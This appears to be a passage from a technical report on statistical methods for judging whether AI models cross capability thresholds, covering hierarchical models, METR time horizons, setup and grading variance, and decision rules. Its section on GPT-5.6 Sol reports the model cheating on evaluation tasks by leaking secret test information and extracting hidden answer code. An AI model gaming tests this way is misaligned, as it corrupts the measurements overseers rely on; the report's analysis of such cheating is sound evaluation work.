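If a model fails all three trials of a task, those trials alone give an estimated pass rate of 0%. Ignoring differences between tasks would instead give the task the group's average pass rate. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two, and the data determine how far it moves toward the average.

The arithmetic is simplest with a beta distribution of task pass rates in place of the normal distribution of log-odds. If the group's average pass rate is m, and two trials of one task have correlation r, the estimate after x passes in N trials is

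(k × m + x) / (k + N), where k = (1 − r) / r.

The group average therefore counts as k extra trials. With r = 0.5, k is 1, which gives these estimates for tasks in an easy group and a hard group:

| Result on the task | Task's own pass rate | Estimate, group average 60% | Estimate, group average 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | **15.0%** | **2.5%** |
| 1 of 3 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 66.7% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
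| 3 of 3 | 100% | 90.0% | 77.5% |

Three failures are more likely to be bad luck in a group where the model usually succeeds. If the tasks in a group were more alike, with r = 0.1, the group average would carry as much weight as nine trials, and the easy-group task with no passes would have an estimated pass rate of 45%.

When every task has the same number of trials, these adjustments largely cancel out in the suite's average. They matter more for a threshold on individual tasks, such as Anthropic's rule that one success among 10 pathogens was enough. Pooling can also mislead in these cases. An AI that passes 3 of 3 trials on one task in a hard group may have mastered that task, but the hierarchical model lowers the estimated pass rate to 77.5% because the AI did badly on the group's other tasks. The calculation assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect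 one task in a group to be easier than another.

### Interval widths in NIST's comparison

Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simpler methods, using a simulation and the real results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test).

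The methods gave similar estimates of the population pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, but their intervals differed in width. A simple average with a standard error based on the number of questions gave the widest intervals, averaging several trials of each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. According to NIST, the simple method is valid for this target but imprecise. Its intervals are too wide for the fixed-suite pass rate.

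The mixed model's extra precision depends on the assumptions that the effects add up on the log-odds scale and that the random effects follow a chosen distribution, usually a normal one. NIST found that mixed models quantify uncertainty more efficiently when they are well specified. A simulation, where the true pass rate is known, can show that the method works when the data fit these assumptions, but not that they will fit a new agent benchmark equally well when it has many tasks that an AI model always or never passes.

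The fitted model also gives information that a single interval does not. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical validity. The table questions varied more in difficulty than the logical validity questions, but the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at each one. An evaluator could therefore gain more from adding table questions than from repeating them. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty of questions was only weakly related to the difficulty their writers assigned, so an evaluator cannot assume that human labels describe difficulty for AI models.

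### The probability that a pass rate exceeds a threshold

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that a verdict on a threshold should rest on probabilities instead of a single score. They fit hierarchical models with Bayesian methods, with priors for μ and the spreads. From the updated distribution, called the posterior, the evaluator can calculate the probability that the true pass rate exceeds a threshold:

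1. Draw several thousand sets of plausible values for μ and the spreads from the posterior.
2. For each set, calculate the population pass rate by averaging over the distribution of tasks and groups.
3. Count the share of these pass rates above the threshold.

For the fixed-suite pass rate, step 2 averages the estimated pass rates of the actual tasks instead.

Claude Opus 4 scored 39.5% on the 42 software problems, with a standard error of 5.5 points under the borrowed correlation of 0.48. With a uniform prior on the pass rate and a normal approximation, the probability that the population pass rate exceeds 50% is roughly 2.8%. Treating all 420 trials as independent would reduce that probability to less than 0.001%.

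With few tasks, the choice of prior can determine the conclusion. Suppose a model passes 4 of 10 tasks, with one trial each, and the threshold is 25%. Three evaluators use different beta priors: one is uniform, and the other two have means of 10% and 40%, each with as much weight as 10 tasks. If the tasks also came from only two codebases, with five tasks each and a correlation of 0.25 between tasks from the same codebase, the design effect would be 2. The results would then carry about as much information as 2 passes in 5 independent tasks.

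| Prior | Probability above 25%, independent tasks | Probability above 25%, two codebases |
|---|---|---|
| Every pass rate equally likely | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| Expects 10% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| Expects 40% | 92.3% | 88.8% |

The evaluator who expects 10% might have based that figure on an earlier model. After allowing for the codebases, that evaluator concludes that the new model is probably below the threshold, while the other two conclude that it is very probably above. An evaluator who publishes a posterior probability should therefore also publish the prior and the results under other reasonable priors. With 40 passes on 100 tasks from 20 such codebases, even the evaluator who expected 10% would get a probability of about 95% that the model is above the threshold.

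### HiBayES with few data points

Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which they expect to become more common because one attempt at an agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. Their first example has far more data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the model gave each domain its own effect:

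- correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)
- logit(pⱼ) = domainⱼ
- domainⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The prior for σ was a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, which favors small differences between domains. The estimates were 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

The conventional 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost identical to the Bayesian ones. Luettgau and colleagues report that the conventional standard errors were much narrower than the Bayesian intervals and warn that relying on them could lead to overconfidence. But they compared one standard error with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on each side. This example therefore does not show that the conventional method understates uncertainty within a domain.

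HiBayES corrected a weighting problem. Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, which is weighted towards reasoning because that domain has more than five times as many questions as the other. HiBayES put the overall estimate midway between the two domain scores. An evaluator could get the same weighting by averaging those scores. With only two domains, any interval for other domains would depend heavily on the prior.

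That prior would be risky with little data. It puts 95% of its probability on a spread below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points near a pass rate of 50%. The coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8 in log-odds, and the model kept them apart only because it had thousands of answers. If the spread were 0.1 and the overall pass rate 50%, a domain with no passes in 10 trials would still get an estimate of about 49%. When a domain has few data points, the method gives stable estimates by relying on information from outside that domain, but those estimates can be wrong.

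In another example, four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that can use tools. Each model made about 10 attempts per task, which would give about 6,600 results, but the total was 11,650. On most tasks, a language model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model, which lets each set of attempts have its own success probability, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial model for agent evaluations. Because the true pass rates behind these real results are unknown, we can't use them to check how often the credible intervals contain the truth.

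HiBayES also treats two language models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can wrongly equate two models when one has had only a few trials, because its wide interval may contain the other's narrow one even if their true pass rates are far apart.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses a logistic model to summarize an agent's results on a suite of tasks in one number, the time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon does not measure how long the agent can work, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

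In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) sets out the method. About 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempts every task eight times. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted pass rate is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that best fit the observed pass rates, with each task weighted by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families do not dominate. Each AI model gets its own fit. The length of task on which it succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

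For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated h at about 12 hours, and its results imply a β of about 0.6. The predicted pass rate is 56% on 8-hour tasks and 42% on 20-hour tasks. Because the curve is flat, a small change in pass rates changes the horizon a lot. Raising the pass rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 55%, with the same slope, would lengthen the horizon to about 17 hours.

METR calculates the uncertainty with a multi-level bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, recomputes the weights and refits the curve. The intervals are wide. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher wrote that they did not know whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Intervals for comparisons between AI models are somewhat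 narrower because the models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models on an enlarged task suite, and most of the new values fell within the earlier intervals. This only partly tests the intervals, since the two suites share many tasks.

### Modelling choices that move the horizon

The bootstrap repeats the same analysis on different tasks, so it does not allow for a wrong curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Other defensible choices had larger effects on Claude Opus 4.6:

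| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| Same slope β for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

Counting all the short tasks as passed shortens Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by three hours, even though it can only improve the model's results. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to correct this. Restricting the suite to private tasks also lowered the horizon, almost entirely because it removed RE-Bench, a set of only five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can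 influence the result.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the AI model's results on it. The curve with the same slope for all AI models predicted best, and it gave a horizon more than three hours shorter than the published one. METR found that reasonable modeling choices generally gave horizons within the existing intervals, and it considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty.

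Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, added the random effects missing from METR's fit. Their model describes a task's difficulty as

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + task effect,

where f is a flexible curve shared by all AI models. A beta-binomial layer also allows repeated attempts by the same AI model at one task to be correlated. They fitted the model to 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and it predicted held-out results better overall than the logistic fit with a shared slope.

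They found that f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI model could therefore progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead found a linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time across several benchmarks. METR's suite could still have a flat stretch even if the relationship is linear over a wide range of tasks. The difference matters for a threshold of a few minutes because, if f is flat there, a tiny improvement in ability could move an AI model across it.

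A task's length also leaves much of its difficulty unexplained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's model leaves out this variation. But a logistic curve fitted to pooled results estimates the average success rate across tasks of each length. Nguyen and Fithian observe that wrongly assuming independent results does not necessarily make the success curve wrong. METR's alternative analyses mostly increased the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. The size and even the direction of the error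 therefore remain in dispute, which makes the 80% horizon a poor basis for a threshold.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in its analysis, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who failed the tasks raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while METR's adjustment for noisy times lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. That supports using horizons to follow a trend, but a threshold decision depends on one AI model's horizon.

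### Thresholds in hours

METR's page of current horizons does not set a threshold in hours. Anthropic's former software checkpoint came close to setting one, since it concerned tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Under METR's model, a horizon above 8 hours means the same as a pass rate above 50% on 8-hour tasks, so a developer could define a threshold either way. Claude Opus 4.5's interval includes both two and eight hours, so it would not have ruled the capability in or out at either length.

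When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Few tasks are that long, so if the upper end of an interval is above 16 hours, it depends mainly on the assumed curve. The lower end rests on more data, so evaluators could still conclude that such an AI model meets a threshold of a few hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new version includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make the results depend less on the end of the curve, but it is harder to measure how long they take people. For most of the longer tasks in its earlier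 suite, METR already used estimates of human time instead of timed attempts.

Anthropic now defines its AI research threshold by speed. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The range includes the threshold, but METR set it by judging many kinds of evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot recalculate the range as they could with published pass counts.

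### When a model is worth its assumptions

A t interval is usually enough for the average pass rate of a suite with dozens of tasks and the same number of trials on each. A hierarchical model is more useful when some tasks have many more trials than others, when the threshold applies to a group with few tasks, or when the evaluator wants to relate success to a variable such as task length. It can also combine results from several AI models to estimate which tasks are hard.

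Before trusting the fit, the evaluator should check that the model can reproduce the kind of data it describes. GPT-5.5's results on the 106 EpiBench problems, with three attempts each, make a simple test:

| Passes out of 3 | Problems observed | Expected, beta-binomial | Expected, same pass rate on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 47.4 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 9 | 11.1 | 43.3 |
| 2 | 13 | 10.7 | 35.4 |
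| 3 | 36 | 36.8 | 9.6 |

The beta-binomial model, with an average pass rate of 45% and a correlation of 0.72, comes close to every count. A model with one pass rate for all problems fits the counts badly. The beta-binomial model's good fit is not strong evidence for it, because both numbers were estimated from the same data. Predicting results left out of the fit is a harder test. The evaluator should leave out whole groups of tasks, as METR did, because results from similar tasks in the fit would make the left-out results too easy to predict.

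To check a Bayesian fit, Luettgau and colleagues run four separate simulations and require them to agree. Agreement shows that the software has calculated the posterior properly, but not that the model is right. The evaluator should also repeat the analysis with wider and narrower priors for the spreads, especially when there are few groups, and compare the result with a t interval or cluster bootstrap. If the hierarchical model gives a much narrower interval, the evaluator should be able to identify the assumption responsible. If the conclusion about a threshold depends on that assumption, adding tasks is better than making the model more elaborate.

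## Accounting for setups, grading errors and invalid trials

All the intervals so far take the setup, the grading and the set of valid trials as given. A problem with any of these can shift many results in the same direction, and running more trials will not average it out.

### Variation shared by a whole run

A setup includes the model version, prompts, tools, budget, hardware limits and scaffold, which is the program that connects the model to its tools and feeds the results back to it. Milletarì and Kundu derive their variance formula for one fixed setup.

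The formula needs another term if the evaluator wants a pass rate that holds across several reasonable setups. Suppose each setup raises or lowers the pass rate on every task by the same random amount, with variance s. In the earlier derivation, trials of two different tasks contributed no covariance. Now every pair of trials contributes s, because all the trials share the setup. With M tasks and N trials of each there are (NM)² pairs, and dividing by (NM)² leaves s unchanged:

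s + v / M + q / (NM).

Neither more tasks nor more trials can reduce s. If the evaluator draws H setups at random and runs the whole suite N times under each, the variance becomes

s / H + v / M + q / (HNM).

Ten runs under one setup provide no estimate of s, because all ten shift together and the spread between them reflects only the chance variation within tasks.

Claude Opus 4's score on the 42 software problems had a fixed-suite standard error of 1.7 percentage points, using the borrowed correlation of 0.48. If different setups moved the true score with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the standard error would depend on how the evaluator divided the runs:

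| Setups | Runs under each | Total trials | Standard error, fixed suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 420 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 4,200 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 420 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 420 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 420 | 2.0 |

Running each of 10 setups once is more informative than running one setup 100 times, and takes a tenth as many trials. Real setups also improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others. For a fixed suite, s already includes this variation if s is the variance of the suite's pass rate across setups. For the population pass rate, this variation adds another term, which shrinks as either H or M grows.

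### Scaffolds and temperature

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds and two temperatures, with 10 runs of each combination, for 60,000 attempts in total. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next token, the small unit of text it writes. The scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal one that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the 10 run pass rates for two of the models:

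| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Across all 12 combinations, the gap between the best and worst of 10 identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. But changing the scaffold moved Devstral-2's score by almost 29 points. A 95% interval computed from its 10 runs at temperature 0.2 would be only ±0.8 points under nano-agent and ±1.1 points under R2E-Gym. If the threshold were 50%, an evaluator would confidently conclude that the model was above it under one scaffold and far below it under the other.

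Temperature made a difference of 11 to 15 points for DeepSWE-preview and almost none for Devstral-2, so an evaluator can't assume that a setting with little effect on one model will have little effect on another.

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so in theory every run is identical. In practice, rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause differences. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 that were trying to fix the same bug and were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led them to search different places, and only one fixed the bug.

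*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents for web development, compared two equivalent runs at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. Two trials of a task with true pass rate ρ differ with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), so half the share of changed results estimates q, the average of ρ(1 − ρ) across tasks, at 0.058. If the changes were independent, the standard error of a single run's pass rate would be 0.8 percentage points, because most changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Changes cancel less in small groups of tasks, and one project's score dropped from 30% to 0% between the two runs.

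### Hardware limits

An agent's benchmark score can also depend on the computer that runs the benchmark. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of 89 command-line tasks. It tried six levels of memory and processor limits while keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. The strictest setup shut down an attempt as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends, and the loosest had no limit.

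Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limit to 2.1% when the limit was three times higher. The score barely changed, since most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points. With more memory, the model could use methods that had been impossible before. The total gain from the strictest setup to the loosest was 6 points, which was statistically significant.

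One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models install a large collection of data-science software, which uses up the available memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. A tight memory limit therefore rewards efficient methods over wasteful ones that a loose limit would allow.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems with 10 attempts at each. Giving the model five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 1.8 points below the 50% threshold on its 45 SWE-bench Verified problems, so an effect of this size would account for most of the gap. The effect could be larger or smaller on that harder subset.

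Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of resources and stopping an attempt if it reaches a higher limit, with the two levels close enough that their scores differ by no more than noise. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers were busier at some hours, but did not measure this effect.

### Settings varied by the AI institutes

In its third joint exercise, the international network of government AI institutes tested two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, the 40 hard tasks of Cybench and the 79 easier tasks of InterCode (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The institutes ran 10 trials of each task and varied the temperature, token limit, prompt and tools one at a time. They then estimated the effects of these changes by fitting hierarchical models with HiBayES.

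Only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E, whose average InterCode score fell by about 39% in relative terms as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. (The exercise's closing summary reports this decline for Model F, which contradicts its detailed results.) Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no statistically significant effect.

The prompt may still have mattered. With one alternative prompt, Model F's average on InterCode fell from 56.5% to 50.8%, and with the other, Model E's fell from 67.5% to 62.0%. The intervals were too wide to distinguish these changes from chance, but a true difference of 5 or 6 points could easily change whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold. The institutes had time to test only two alternative prompts, both of which changed the general instructions on how to reason.

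Changing a task's wording may matter more. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on tests of 14 models in which agents often handled infrastructure faults well but could fail when the same request was worded differently. The NIST draft warns that a statistical analysis may leave out variation from prompt formats and task environments.

The institutes also used one set of runs to estimate scores at every token limit below the one they had set. They ran attempts with a high limit, then counted a success at a lower limit only if the attempt had used no more than that many tokens. Both models stopped improving before 1 million tokens. Model E used its full limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped. This method works only if a model would behave the same way under a lower limit, which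 may be false if the model is given the limit and plans around it.

### Correcting for grading errors

A grader can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Let a be the false-pass rate, the chance that the grader passes an attempt that truly failed, and let b be the false-fail rate, the chance that it fails an attempt that truly succeeded. If the true pass rate is p, the measured pass rate m is on average

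m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The first term counts the successes that the grader accepts, and the second counts the failures it wrongly passes. Solving for p gives the corrected pass rate:

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b).

The correction also divides the standard error by 1 − a − b, which widens the interval even when the evaluator knows both error rates exactly.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.2% against the threshold of 50%. Suppose the tests wrongly rejected 5% of correct solutions and wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect ones. The corrected score would be

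(0.482 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.05) = 0.502,

which is above the threshold. If the false-pass rate were 2% instead, the corrected score would be 49.7%, below it again. These error rates are invented, but they show that a score this close to a threshold needs a very accurate grader. At a true pass rate of 50%, the measured score is below 50% by half the difference between b and a, so a difference of 3.6 points is enough to explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's whole gap.

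The evaluator also has to estimate the error rates. If experts checked 100 correct solutions and found that the tests had rejected 5, the exact 95% interval for the false-fail rate would be 1.6% to 11.3%. Even with no false passes, the corrected score could range from 49.0% to 54.4%, before allowing for the uncertainty in the measured score.

Errors are often much more common when another language model does the grading. In a separate part of the joint exercise, two models judged whether AI agents had behaved safely in fraud and data-leak scenarios. One model's verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the annotators. To correct a score, the evaluator needs to know how often each type of error occurs, not just the overall disagreement rate. The correction also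 increases the standard error, by 43% if the false-pass rate is 20% and the false-fail rate is 10%.

### Flawed tasks

The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every task, but many come from a few defective tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any flaws they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had defects in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working programs.

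The audit covered problems the model struggled with, and a model is especially likely to fail repeatedly on a problem with a broken test, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 defective problems are 16.4% of the full set. The 362 problems outside the audit may also have defects, including tests that accept wrong solutions, which such an audit would tend to miss.

A few impossible tasks can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 21.7 of the 45 problems in Anthropic's subset, or 48.2%. If two of the 45 were impossible despite Anthropic's screening, the model would have solved 50.5% of the remaining 43.

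An evaluator who looks for defects only in the tasks a model failed will mostly find reasons to raise its score. Reviewers should therefore also check tasks the model passed, ideally without knowing the results.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking (a correlation of 0.958). Like the choice of cutoff for a pass, such fixes matter little for comparing agents but could move an agent across a fixed threshold.

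Removing easy tasks, by contrast, lowers a model's pass rate. The fourth version of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because the latest models solved them every time. Evaluators can now tell from the benchmark's version number what to do with old results. If the first number changes, they must run the trials again. If the second changes, they need only regrade them, and if the third changes, the results still stand.

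### Crashes, refusals and timeouts

Some trials are invalid because they don't end in a genuine pass or fail. Suppose that, of 100 trials of one task, 46 pass, 44 fail and 10 are invalid. The pass rate is 46% if the invalid trials count as failures, 51.1% if the evaluator discards them and 56% if they count as passes. Discarding them avoids bias only if they would have passed as often as the others. That condition did not hold in Anthropic's hardware experiment, where most of the attempts that crashed under the strictest limit were already on course to fail.

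Rerunning crashed trials can also bias the results. If a trial crashes whenever the model uses a memory-intensive method, rerunning it until it finishes keeps only the attempts in which the model used a different method. Evaluators should rerun a trial only when the crash had nothing to do with the model's actions, such as when a server failed, and should otherwise treat the resource limit as part of the setup.

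The cause of a failed attempt is not always obvious. On InterCode, a search for error messages found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of 10 attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues suggest considering whether to exclude tasks on which such faults repeatedly cause failures, but note that the tasks were still solvable and that a more capable model would probably have found a way around the faults. An evaluator who excludes a task should exclude it for every model, including those that passed it.

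Refusals are a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and a malicious user might overcome the refusal. Counting refusals as failures can therefore make a capable model seem safely below a threshold. Discarding them can leave only the less harmful tasks, so it is better to test a version of the model without the safeguards that cause refusals.

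A model that times out has failed within the time allowed, but it might have succeeded with more time. The Terminal-Bench maintainers now allow eight hours for every task, and the leading models rarely run out of time. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the maximum length.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

How cheating is treated changed one estimate more than any other choice described so far. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained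 the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same type of scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Under its standard rule, METR counts cheating as failure. The highest estimate is about 24 times the estimate under that rule and far outside its interval, because the interval does not account for the choice of rule. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon, so the resulting interval is very wide.

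METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as failure is therefore cautious if the evaluator wants to show that the model has reached a threshold, but not if the aim is to rule the capability out. It can also mislead when the threshold concerns hacking, because breaking into the test environment may itself be evidence of the ability. The most informative response is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might therefore help, but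 the evaluator would have to report them as a change of setup.

### Varying the setup on purpose

An evaluator can learn how much the setup matters only by changing it. For incidental features, such as the server, the time of day or the wording of a request, the evaluator can sample several versions and average the results. Suppose a fixed suite gives scores of 36%, 38%, 40%, 41% and 45% under five such setups. The mean is 40%, the standard deviation is 3.4 points and the standard error is 1.5 points. With only five setups, the t multiplier is 2.78, so the 95% interval runs from 35.8% to 44.2%.

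When a threshold concerns what a model can do with good elicitation, the evaluator should report the score under each combination of scaffold, tools and token budget rather than average them. Any claim that the model is below the threshold should be based on the highest score. Averaging Devstral-2's scores under the two scaffolds would give 49%, which describes neither of them and would hide the higher score of 63.5%.

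The highest of several scores is too high on average, because choosing the highest favors scores raised by chance. If five setups were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.7 points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 2 points on average. Scoring the selected setup on new runs avoids this bias.

Varying the environment can also expose successes that occur only when the environment stays the same. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's successful actions on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and wrote a small script that replayed them without using any information from the screen. The script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model's 70.6%. On DigiWorld, where the data, appearance and starting screen change between attempts, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

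### Rules for invalid trials

The evaluator should write the rules for invalid trials before seeing any results, because a choice made afterwards can be a choice of verdict. In the joint exercise, some human annotators forced difficult cases into a pass or fail while others more readily marked them as impossible to assess. Written rules can reduce such differences. For a test meant to rule a capability out, they could be:

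| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| Server or network failure unrelated to the model's actions | Repeat the trial, up to a fixed number of times |
| Model exceeds the memory, time or token limit | Count as a failure, and test a higher limit on some of the tasks |
| Refusal | Repeat with a version of the model that does not refuse |
| Cheating | Close the loophole and repeat; if that is impossible, report the score with cheating counted both ways |
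| Defective task | Fix it and run it again for every model, or remove it for every model |

The evaluator should also publish how many trials each rule affected in each task. Others can then recalculate the score twice, first counting all unresolved trials as failures and then counting them all as passes. If both scores lead to the same verdict, the treatment of those trials does not affect it.

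## Deciding whether the threshold is crossed

An evaluator needs a decision rule to turn an estimate and its interval into a verdict. Two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same score, mainly because they put the burden of proof on different people.

### Three rules and the burden of proof

Each of the basic rules compares one number with the threshold:

- Point estimate: the model has crossed the threshold if its measured pass rate is above it.
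- Rule in: the model counts as having crossed only if the lower bound of the interval is above the threshold.
- Rule out: the model counts as having crossed unless the upper bound of the interval is below the threshold.

Suppose a model scores 47%, with an interval from 38% to 56%, and the threshold is 50%. Under the rule-in rule, the developer has no new duties, because nobody has shown that the model exceeds 50%. Under the rule-out rule, the duties apply, because the developer has not shown that the model is below 50%. Under the point-estimate rule, the duties do not apply, because 47% is below 50%. This rule ignores the interval, so it treats a score from five tasks the same as a score from five thousand.

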